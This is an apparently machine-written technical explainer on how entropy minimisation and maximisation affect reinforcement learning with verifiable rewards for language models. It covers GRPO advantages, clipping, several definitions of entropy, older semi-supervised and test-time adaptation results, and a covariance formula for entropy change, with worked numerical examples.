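# Entropy as a training signal in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: minimisation, maximisation and how each fails

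## Entropy, verifiable rewards and how the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises and coding tasks. The model produces several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the things it could write. It changes during RLVR even when nobody tries to change it, and researchers have also tried to control it by working on the same few terms of the training procedure. Some lower it, arguing that a model's confident answers tend to be right, while others keep it high, arguing that a model has to keep trying alternatives to learn.

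### A language model as a policy

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine then draws one token and adds it to the text. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in a given situation. A language model is a policy in this sense, with the next token as the action and the text so far as the situation.

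Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $y_t$ for its token at position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The same model is therefore a policy over single tokens and over complete responses, and its entropy can differ considerably between the two levels. A complete response sampled during training is called a rollout.

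### Rewards that a program can check

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented language models, introduced the name RLVR. The usual method before it, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second neural network to predict which responses people would prefer and uses its score as the reward. RLVR replaces the second network with a function that returns a fixed positive number if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. In *Tulu 3*, the checker for school arithmetic problems compared the last number in the response with the stored answer. For instructions with explicit constraints, a separate routine for each type of constraint tested whether the response met it.

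In mathematics, such a check covers only the final answer, so a response earns the full reward if it makes two mistakes that cancel out, and no reward if it makes an error in the last line of an otherwise sound argument.

The objective in *Tulu 3* also subtracts a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference copy of itself. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point.

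### One step of GRPO

Most of the work on entropy in RLVR uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO as a less computationally demanding form of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score of a response. GRPO drops that network and instead uses the average score of a group of responses sampled for the same prompt.

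Suppose the problem is to count the two-digit primes that end in 3. There are six (13, 23, 43, 53, 73 and 83). The model produces eight rollouts, and their final answers are 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 5 and 8. The checker gives the first two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. GRPO then converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which states how much better or worse that rollout did than its group:

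$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here the group size $G$ is 8, the group's mean reward $\bar r$ is 0.25 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its rewards is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$, so the eight advantages sum to zero. These figures follow the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), which divides by $G$ when computing the variance. Dividing by $G-1$ would give about +1.62 and −0.54. The scale of the rewards doesn't affect the advantages, so they are the same in *DAPO*, which uses rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0.

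Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make a token more probable. The update adds up these gradients, each multiplied by its token's advantage. This pushes up the probability of each token in the two correct rollouts and, less strongly, pushes down the probability of each token in the six wrong ones. GRPO doesn't identify which tokens led to the reward, so an idle remark in a correct solution gets the same advantage of +1.73 as the decisive step.

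If a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, the formula reduces to $+\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a correct rollout and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one. A single correct rollout among eight therefore has an advantage of +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as one of the method's biases that problems the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong produce larger advantages than problems in between.

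When all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean. Each numerator and the standard deviation are then zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Implementations commonly add a small constant to the denominator, as *AgentMath* (2025) does, which makes the advantages zero. Such a group contributes nothing to the update except through the KL penalty, if there is one. *DAPO* discards these groups and samples more prompts until the batch contains only groups with both right and wrong rollouts.

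### Clipping

Generating rollouts is slow, so many systems take several gradient steps on one batch of them. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts, and large further steps on old samples can do damage. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by clipping, which GRPO inherits. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollout. The contribution of that token to the objective is

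$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where clip replaces any value outside the interval by the nearer end, and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. GRPO averages this quantity over the tokens of each rollout and then over the group, and the training maximises the result, which can be called $J(\theta)$.

For a token in a correct rollout with advantage +1.73, the contribution to the objective rises with the token's probability until the ratio reaches 1.2. It then stays at about 2.08, so making the token more likely gains nothing further. For a token with advantage −0.58, the contribution goes flat once the ratio falls to 0.8. The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided. If a token from a wrong rollout has become more probable, with a ratio of 1.3, the unclipped term applies and the update still lowers its probability.

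*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping removes the incentive to change a token's ratio further but does not constrain the ratio itself, so updates to other tokens can still push it outside the interval. Clipping also has no effect on the first gradient step after sampling, when every ratio equals 1. *DeepSeekMath* took one step per batch and *DAPO* takes sixteen, so the same clipping formula can have a large effect in one system and almost none in another.

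The limit is also relative to a token's starting probability. *DAPO* gives the example of two tokens with probabilities 0.01 and 0.9. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, clipping removes the incentive to raise the first above 0.012. The limit for the second would be 1.08, which never binds because a probability cannot exceed 1. This asymmetry is one way clipping affects entropy.

### Three entropies

The Shannon entropy of a probability distribution $p$ is $H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain, 0.69 when two outcomes are equally likely, and 1.39 when four are. If one of the four has a probability of 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the entropy falls to 0.17. For a language model, the entropy depends on what counts as an outcome.

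Token entropy takes the next token as the outcome, and researchers usually average it over the positions in a response:

$$H_{\text{tok}}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Trajectory entropy takes the whole response as the outcome:

$$H_{\text{traj}} = -\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so researchers estimate trajectory entropy by sampling responses and averaging their negative log-probabilities. Trajectory entropy depends on response length. If a model faces an even choice between two tokens at each of ten positions, it has 1,024 equally likely responses, a token entropy of 0.69 nats and a trajectory entropy of 6.93 nats. With twenty positions, the token entropy is still 0.69 nats, but the trajectory entropy doubles.

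*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sums the token entropies where others average them. Under that definition, the token-level and trajectory-level measures agree in expectation, by the chain rule for entropy, but they still score individual rollouts differently. For example, if one token has probability 0.8 and another 0.2, the token entropy is 0.50 whichever is sampled, but the negative log-probability is 0.22 for the likely token and 1.61 for the other. The trajectory score therefore depends on which token is sampled at each position, while the token score depends on how spread out the probabilities are there. Papers also differ in what they call "policy entropy". *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it over whole responses, whereas other papers use it for the token average.

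Semantic entropy takes the meaning as the outcome. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it because a model undecided between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is not undecided about anything that matters. Their method samples several responses and sorts them into groups $c$ with the same meaning, using a smaller model to test whether each of two sentences implies the other. It then computes the entropy over the groups:

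$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

In one of their illustrations, the answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Merging the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a semantic entropy of 0.33. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, later used the measure to detect arbitrary false statements. Sorting is easy for problems with a short final answer, since responses with the same answer go together. The eight rollouts on the primes problem fall into groups of two, four, one and one, which gives an estimated semantic entropy of 1.21.

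Token entropy and semantic entropy can differ greatly. Suppose a model chooses evenly between two synonyms at each of ten positions, then gives the answer 6 with certainty. The average token entropy is 0.63 nats and there are 1,024 possible texts, but the semantic entropy is zero because they all give the same answer. A correctness reward would yield no update on this prompt, whether 6 is right or wrong. Minimising token entropy would still narrow the wording once the synonym choices became slightly uneven, without changing the answer. If a hundred-token response instead has 99 certain tokens and ends with an even choice between the answers 6 and 7, the average token entropy is only 0.007 nats, although the semantic entropy is as high as it can be for two answers.

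### Entropy as the whole reward, or as an added term

One of Agarwal and colleagues' methods uses entropy as the whole reward, with no checker. Each rollout's reward is its negative entropy, computed with either the trajectory or the token estimate, and the method compares it with the average for the other rollouts on the same prompt. Training therefore favours rollouts in which the model was more confident than average. Another of their methods has no reward and uses gradient descent to reduce the summed token entropy directly as a loss.

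The older practice adds entropy to an objective that already contains a reward. Schulman and colleagues include such a term, an entropy bonus, to keep the policy exploring, and they add it with a plus sign to a quantity that the algorithm maximises. Most software minimises a loss, so the sign flips. One expression covers all the cases:

$$L(\theta) = -\,w\,J(\theta) \;-\; \lambda\,H(\pi_\theta), \qquad \text{with } L \text{ minimised}$$

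Here $J$ is the objective built from correctness rewards, and $w$ is 1 if that objective is used and 0 if not. A positive $\lambda$ gives an entropy bonus, which pushes entropy up, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes it down. If $\lambda$ is negative and $w = 0$, low entropy is the only goal. The phrase "entropy loss" is ambiguous, unlike the sign of $\lambda$ in this expression. It can mean the term $-H$ inside a loss, which raises entropy when minimised, or $H$ itself treated as the loss, which lowers it.

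### Where the reward comes from

Whether raising or lowering entropy helps may well depend on what else is guiding the model, so experiments need to be grouped by supervision. Those in the literature fall into four categories, and the same eight rollouts on the primes problem can illustrate each one.

| Supervision | Which rollouts earn 1 | Resulting advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label (6) | The two that answer 6 | +1.73 for those two, −0.58 for the rest |
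| No label, majority vote | The four that answer 7 | +1.00 for those four, −1.00 for the rest |
| Random reward | Each one with probability one half | Vary with the coin flips; zero on average for every rollout |
| Wrong label (5) | The one that answers 5 | +2.65 for that one, −0.38 for the rest |

Without labels, the reward has to come from the model's own output. Negative entropy is one such reward. Another is majority voting, which rewards answers that match the most common one in the group. In this group the most common answer is wrong, and the update makes it even more common.

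Chen and colleagues define a random reward as a fair coin flip, independent of both prompt and response, so it carries no information about correctness. In a group of eight responses, the chance that all the rewards are equal is only 2 in 256, so nearly every group has unequal rewards and still updates the model in some direction.

With a wrong label, unlike a coin flip, the checker rewards the same false answer each time the problem comes up, and both correct rollouts get a negative advantage. A wrong label can also be harmless. If the stored answer had been 40, no rollout would have matched it, all rewards would have been zero and the group would have dropped out. The damage from label noise therefore depends on whether the model tends to give the false answers. Real datasets mix right and wrong labels, even when they are carefully annotated. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20 per cent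 of annotations are incorrect in PRM800K, a collection of trained annotators' judgements on reasoning steps.

### Pass@k and calibration

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ sampled responses. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each response to a problem is correct independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a model has a 90 per cent chance of solving a problem with $p = 0.25$ in eight responses. Evaluators often sample more than $k$ responses and calculate the fraction of subsets of size $k$ that contain a correct one. If two of eight responses are correct, 55 of the 70 possible subsets of four contain a correct response, so the estimate of pass@4 for that problem is 0.79.

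Which of two models scores higher on pass@k can change as $k$ grows. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others scores 0.5 at every $k$. A model with a 25 per cent chance on every problem scores 0.25 at $k = 1$ and 0.90 at $k = 8$. Training that concentrates probability on fewer responses can turn a model like the second into one like the first, and pass@1 alone would show only the improvement. A related measure, maj@k, scores the most common answer among $k$ samples. The eight rollouts on the primes problem succeed under pass@8 but fail under maj@8.

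A model is calibrated if about 80 per cent of the answers to which it gives probability 0.8 are right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. If only 60 per cent of those answers are right, it is overconfident. Calibration doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives 0.99 to its right answers and 0.90 to its wrong ones is badly calibrated, but its confidence still ranks every right answer above every wrong one. A model that gives 0.7 to every answer and is right 70 per cent of the time is calibrated on those answers, but its confidence can't be used to tell which are right. Methods that reward a rollout for being more confident than its peers need confidence to rank right answers above wrong ones among responses to the same prompt.

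## The two older arguments: confident classifiers and exploring agents

Minimising and maximising entropy are both older than language models. Researchers lowered entropy in semi-supervised learning, where a classifier learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and raised it in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trying actions and observing the rewards. The arguments for the two practices rest on different assumptions about where the data come from and how much the learner already knows, so they don't conflict in their original settings. A language model in RLVR meets some of the assumptions of each.

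### Putting the boundary where data are sparse

A classifier gives each input $x$ a probability $f_k(x)$ for every class $k$, and ordinary training raises the log-probability of the correct labels. Grandvalet and Bengio pointed out in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004) that unlabelled examples contribute nothing to this objective. If the label is unknown, the likelihood of the example is the sum of the probabilities of all classes, which is 1 whatever the parameters are, so its logarithm is always 0. Unlabelled inputs can therefore help only if one assumes some relation between where the inputs lie and which classes they belong to.

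Grandvalet and Bengio assumed that the classes are well separated. Suppose that pictures of cats and pictures of dogs form two dense clouds, with few pictures in between. A boundary through the gap leaves almost every picture far from it, where the classifier is confident. A boundary through the middle of a cloud leaves many pictures close to it, where the classifier is unsure. Low average entropy on the unlabelled pictures is then evidence that the boundary lies in the gap. Their objective, which training maximises, adds this preference to the usual one:

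$$C(\theta) = \sum_{i\ \text{labelled}} \log f_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{i\ \text{unlabelled}} \sum_k f_k(x_i)\log f_k(x_i)$$

The inner sum on the right is negative entropy, so a positive $\gamma$ pushes entropy down, like a negative $\lambda$ in the loss given earlier. A classifier that can change abruptly between neighbouring points could be confident everywhere without finding any gap, so they also added a smoothness penalty.

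In their main experiment, the inputs came from two Gaussian distributions in 50 dimensions, with 50 to 200 labelled examples and up to 100 times as many unlabelled ones. Averaged over 75 settings, the error was 14.9 per cent with the labelled examples alone and 14.1 per cent with the entropy term. The same classifier reached 10.4 per cent when trained with every label, so the entropy term closed less than a fifth of the gap. Unlabelled data helped most when the distributions overlapped little. On photographs of facial expressions, the error fell from 53.6 to 52.0 per cent, a difference within the margins they reported.

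Grandvalet and Bengio also built a case in which unlabelled data should not help. The two clouds stayed the same, but the true boundary now cut through the middle of each. A large $\gamma$ would favour placing the boundary in the gap between the clouds, which is the wrong place. The entropy term did no harm because they chose $\gamma$ by testing candidate values on held-out labelled examples, and the chosen values were close to zero. This safeguard depends on labels, so a method without them cannot use it.

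### Pseudo-labels

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) used a simpler procedure that, at every update, treats the network's most probable class for an unlabelled example as the true label. The weight on the loss for these examples is zero for the first 100 epochs (passes through the data) and then rises steadily to 3 by epoch 600. The delay matters because the early guesses are poor, and a high weight disturbs learning even on the labelled examples.

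On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, pseudo-labels cut the error from 8.57 to 5.03 per cent with 600 labels and from 3.72 to 2.80 per cent with 3,000. Average entropy on the unlabelled digits fell from 0.035 to 0.007 nats. Lee describes the method as equivalent to entropy regularisation. Both losses are lowest when one class has all the probability, but they produce updates of different sizes. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the favoured class and let $z$ be its score minus the other class's score, before the network converts scores to probabilities. Gradient descent on the entropy changes $z$ in proportion to $z\,p(1-p)$, while a pseudo-label changes it in proportion to $1-p$. At $p = 0.51$ the value is 0.01 for entropy and 0.49 for the pseudo-label, and at $p = 0.9$ it is 0.20 for entropy and 0.10 for the pseudo-label. Pseudo-labels therefore have the largest effect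 where the network has almost no preference, and entropy minimisation has very little effect there. Both methods strengthen the class the network already favours, whether or not it is correct. In language models, majority-vote rewards apply the idea of pseudo-labels, and entropy-minimisation rewards apply Grandvalet and Bengio's idea.

### Tent: entropy as the only loss

Grandvalet and Bengio's method and Lee's both kept a loss term for labelled data. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) removed it in *Tent*, which keeps adjusting a trained image classifier during use, on new, unlabelled images, with the entropy of its predictions as the only loss. They chose entropy because, on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, and heavier corruption went with higher entropy.

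With a single image, the loss can be minimised trivially by giving all the probability to the class that is already most likely. Tent therefore works on batches of images that share the same parameters. In each normalisation layer, it re-estimates the mean and variance of the features from the new images and trains only the scale and shift that follow, which make up less than 1 per cent of the network's parameters. In Tent's experiments, updating all the parameters never improved on the original classifier.

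On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial noise, blur and weather effects, Tent reached an error of 44.0 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent for re-estimating the means and variances alone. A classifier trained on photographed house numbers had an error of 18.2 per cent on MNIST digits, and one pass of Tent reduced it to 10.0 per cent. But when a classifier trained on MNIST was tested on the house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3 to 79.8 per cent.

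Batches don't rule out the trivial solution altogether. If the shared parameters shift so that one class wins for every image, the entropy is zero across the whole batch. A labelled term would make this expensive, because the labelled examples of every other class would count as errors. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, recorded the collapse as it happened. Under severe noise, one network gradually came to predict the same class for almost all inputs. The size of its gradients jumped as the collapse began and then dropped nearly to zero, so the loss no longer gave the network any reason to leave that state. They also measured accuracy on a stream that mixed 15 types of corruption:

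| Network and severity of corruption | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy with Tent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation, severe | 30.6 | 13.4 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation, moderate | 54.0 | 33.1 |
| Vision transformer, severe | 29.9 | 16.5 |
| Vision transformer, moderate | 53.8 | 70.2 |

With moderate corruption, the two networks started with almost the same accuracy, but Tent helped one and badly damaged the other, so starting with a decent classifier is not sufficient for Tent to help. It isn't strictly necessary either. When the images arrived sorted by class, the vision transformer's accuracy rose from 9.4 to 32.7 per cent on one kind of noise, but fell from 26.3 to 12.0 per cent on images with frost.

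How long the adaptation runs also matters, because most of the benefit comes early and the process does damage later if nothing stops it. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) ran Tent on streams of 7.5 million images whose corruption changed slowly. On the easiest streams, Tent averaged 3.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 34.1 per cent for the same network without adaptation. Adapting with a related entropy loss and restoring the original parameters every 1,000 steps gave 49.3 per cent.

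The usual explanation for the early benefit is that confident predictions are mostly right, so strengthening them spreads correct information to harder images. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, tested this by removing every image that the network classified correctly at the start and adapting it on the rest. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.5 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent when nothing was removed. In their account, entropy minimisation pulls the network's internal representations of the images into tighter clusters. At first the clusters stay close to those of the original training images, and accuracy rises. After many steps they drift away, and accuracy falls even though the clusters are still tight. The result weakens the first argument, since the method can work for a reason other than the one its inventors gave. It also suggests that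 uncertain images aren't always harmful, which conflicts with the common remedy for collapse, described in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), of discarding images whose entropy exceeds a threshold.

### Entropy for exploration

A reinforcement learning agent learns from the actions it tries rather than from a fixed set of examples, so its policy determines its data. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.5 and another always gives 1. An agent that happens to pull the first lever several times is rewarded each time, becomes more likely to pull it again, and may almost stop trying the second before learning what it gives. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, describes this as a general risk of methods that reinforce sampled actions: if the sample doesn't include the best action, they over-reinforce the best of the others. An entropy bonus counters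 this by keeping every action reasonably likely.

Williams and Peng (1991) gave an early version of the argument for maximising entropy in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They compared variants of REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a sampled action more likely in proportion to the reward it earned, for finding the input at which a function is highest. The variant that also maximised entropy did especially well on tasks with more hierarchical structure.

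Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used entropy for a different purpose. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour. The routes of real drivers in their data were noisy and often not the best available. Many probability distributions over routes fit such data equally well, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the one that assumes nothing beyond the fit. When each action has a predictable result, a route's probability under that distribution is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Two equally good routes are then equally likely, and a slightly worse one is slightly less likely. The entropy represents what an observer doesn't know about the driver, and exploration plays no part in the argument.

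Soft actor-critic, an algorithm that Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018 and that became widely used in robot control, puts the same exponential form to work for an agent that is still learning. The agent maximises the sum of its rewards and its entropies over all steps:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \,\big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to entropy. Because later entropy also counts, the agent has a reason to reach situations in which several actions are still good. The narrower entropy bonus in PPO raises entropy in the situations already sampled but doesn't count future entropy towards an action's value. Shen notes that both kinds of entropy-regularised method brought clear gains in robotics and games.

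### The optimal policy

For a single decision, the optimum has a closed form. Let $r(a)$ be the reward for action $a$. The agent maximises

$$F(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \alpha \sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

Define a candidate policy

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\exp(r(a)/\alpha)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{b} \exp(r(b)/\alpha)$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a) + \alpha \log Z$. Substituting this into $F$ yields

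$$F(\pi) = \alpha \log Z \;-\; \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero if $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. An action whose reward is higher than another's by $\alpha$ is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the best action gets all the probability, and as $\alpha$ grows, the policy approaches a uniform one. The result extends to several steps if $r(a)$ also includes expected future rewards and entropy, and to whole responses if each response counts as one action and $H$ is the trajectory entropy.

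### What a large vocabulary does to the optimum

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, contrast the roughly 10 actions of an Atari video game with the roughly 150,000 tokens in a language model's vocabulary. Suppose that one option earns 1 and all the others earn 0. With $N$ options, the optimal policy gives the good one a probability of

$$\frac{e^{1/\alpha}}{e^{1/\alpha} + N - 1}$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, $e^{1/\alpha}$ is about 22,026. Among 10 options, the good one has a probability of 22,026/22,035, which is over 99.9 per cent. Among 150,000, it has 22,026/172,025, or about 13 per cent. Each bad token has only about 0.0006 per cent, but together they have 87 per cent. This happens because choosing uniformly among 150,000 tokens earns an entropy bonus of $0.1 \times \ln 150{,}000 \approx 1.19$, which is more than the reward of 1 for always being right. Choosing uniformly among 10 options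 earns a bonus of only 0.23.

At $\alpha = 0.05$, $e^{1/\alpha}$ is about 485 million, and the good option gets over 99.9 per cent of the probability with either 10 or 150,000 options. Its share falls to half when $\alpha$ rises to $1/\ln(N-1)$, which is 0.46 for 10 options and 0.084 for 150,000. A coefficient that works for a video game can therefore be far too high for a language model, although for a single decision a modest reduction fixes the problem.

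The probability of choosing a good option also depends on how many there are. If ten of the 150,000 tokens earn a reward of 1, together they receive about 59 per cent of the probability at $\alpha = 0.1$. Shen found a similar pattern in an artificial problem with 100,000 actions, where an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but gave no gain with five or fewer.

Longer responses are more likely to include a bad token. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the chance of choosing one, $\epsilon$, is only 0.03 per cent per step, but Huang and colleagues observe that a response of $T$ tokens avoids them all with probability $(1-\epsilon)^T$. This is 73 per cent for 1,000 tokens and 8 per cent for 8,000. With 10 options, it stays above 99.9 per cent at both lengths. The calculation overstates the risk by assuming that any bad token ruins the response, since models sometimes correct their own mistakes.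 It also understates the risk by assuming a reward of 1 at every token, whereas RLVR gives one reward per response. If exactly one response of 100 tokens were correct, $\alpha$ would have to fall below about 0.0008 for the optimal policy to choose it half the time. Shen's upper bound on the reward lost to the entropy term likewise grows with the response length times the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

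These figures describe the objective's optimum. A real run starts from a concentrated distribution and stops long before reaching that optimum, so the figures indicate which way the objective pushes the distribution and how that effect scales, but not the outcome of a given experiment. Evidence on entropy bonuses in language models has to come from training runs.

### Which assumptions survive in a pretrained model

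A pretrained language model fits one premise of each argument well, but the others less well. It is already competent on many problems, as Tent requires, and it learns only from responses it samples, which is a premise of the exploration argument.

Grandvalet and Bengio's unlabelled inputs are fixed, so a classifier can lower its entropy on an input only by changing its prediction. In RLVR only the prompts are fixed, and token entropy is an average over text that the model writes. It can fall because the model becomes more decisive at the same point in its reasoning, or because the model moves to text that is easy to continue, such as a repeated phrase. The semi-supervised argument does not support lowering entropy in the second way.

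The assumption that classes are well separated is also doubtful, since the right entropy at a choice between synonyms isn't zero. Final answers fit the original argument better because a mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, so the argument supports majority voting and semantic entropy more than token entropy. Even for final answers, nothing clearly corresponds to a gap in the data. The most common answer is a good guess when mistakes scatter over many wrong answers, but a bad one when they agree, as they did when four of the eight rollouts on the primes problem answered 7.

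Tent's evidence also comes from comparing different inputs. Wang and colleagues showed that a classifier is right more often on images where its prediction has low entropy. The equivalent for a language model would be greater confidence on the problems it can solve. But GRPO compares only rollouts on the same problem, so confidence could separate easy problems from hard ones very well and still be useless as a reward.

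The exploration argument suits an agent that starts with no useful preferences, such as an untrained robot. For $N$ options, $H(\pi) = \log N - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{uniform})$, so an entropy bonus penalises moving away from random choice. For a language model, random choice means discarding what it learned in pretraining about which tokens make sense. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) replaces the uniform distribution with the original language model $\rho$, which turns the bonus into the KL penalty that many RLVR systems use. By the same derivation as before, the optimum for a single decision with penalty weight $\beta$ is proportional to $\rho(a)\exp(r(a)/\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a good token that starts with a probability of 1 per cent ends with 99.6 per cent, however large the vocabulary is. One that starts at one in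 a million ends with about 2 per cent. The penalty preserves what the model learned in pretraining, but it gives little help in finding good tokens that start with very low probability, which was the original purpose of exploration.

Finally, the exponential formula takes the reward as given. If a coin flip decides the reward, every response has the same expected reward and the optimal policy is uniform at any positive $\alpha$. Similarly, when all GRPO rollouts for a prompt are correct, the advantages are zero, but an entropy bonus still pushes the policy towards random text. If the stored answer is wrong, the formula favours responses that give that answer, and more strongly when $\alpha$ is smaller.

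## Theory: what makes entropy fall, and where rewarding confidence leads

RLVR changes a model's entropy even if the objective contains no entropy term. Each update makes some tokens more probable and others less, which narrows or widens the distribution depending on which tokens the advantages favour. A formula predicts whether a single update will raise or lower entropy. A theorem describes where the model ends up after repeated updates that reward its own most common answer.

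### The covariance formula

Consider one context in which the model has to choose the next token. The model computes a score $z_a$, called a logit, for each token $a$ and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi(a) = e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. Suppose an update changes each logit by a small amount $\Delta z_a$. To first order, the probabilities change by

$$\Delta\pi(a) \approx \pi(a)\Big(\Delta z_a - \sum_b \pi(b)\,\Delta z_b\Big)$$

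so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. The entropy $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$ then changes by $-\sum_a \Delta\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, because the other term in the derivative is the sum of the $\Delta\pi(a)$, which is zero. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\ \Delta z_a\big)$$

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, used this result to explain why entropy falls in RLVR. The remaining step is to relate the logits to the advantages. Under natural policy gradient, a method that rescales the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the distribution, each logit changes by the step size $\eta$ times the token's advantage. This gives the best-known form of the result:

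$$\Delta H \approx -\,\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\ A(a)\big)$$

Under natural policy gradient, entropy falls if likely tokens tend to have higher advantages than unlikely ones, and rises if they tend to have lower advantages. The sign of the covariance between $\log \pi(a)$ and $A(a)$ therefore determines the direction of the change. Natural policy gradient is too slow for most language-model training. The ordinary policy gradient changes each token's logit by $\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$, so $\pi(a)A(a)$ replaces $A(a)$ in the covariance.

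Take two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and advantages +0.5 and −2. The average advantage is $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0$, so the covariance is the average of the log-probability times the advantage:

$$0.8 \times (-0.223) \times 0.5 \;+\; 0.2 \times (-1.609) \times (-2) \approx 0.55$$

At a step size of 0.1, the formula predicts an entropy change of −0.055. The exact change is about −0.056. The logits move by +0.05 and −0.2, the probabilities become 0.837 and 0.163, and the entropy drops from 0.5004 to 0.4446. With the advantages reversed to −0.5 and +2, the formula predicts +0.055 and the exact change is +0.054. In the original case, the ordinary policy gradient would also lower entropy, but only by about 0.018.

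The eight rollouts on the primes problem show how the source of the reward affects the result. Treat each final answer as a single action, with the observed shares as probabilities: 0.5 for the answer 7, 0.25 for 6, and 0.125 each for 5 and 8. The advantages given earlier then lead to these predictions:

| Reward | Covariance | Predicted change in answer entropy at $\eta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label (6) | −0.10 | +0.010 |
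| Majority vote (7) | +0.52 | −0.052 |
| Wrong label (5) | −0.33 | +0.033 |

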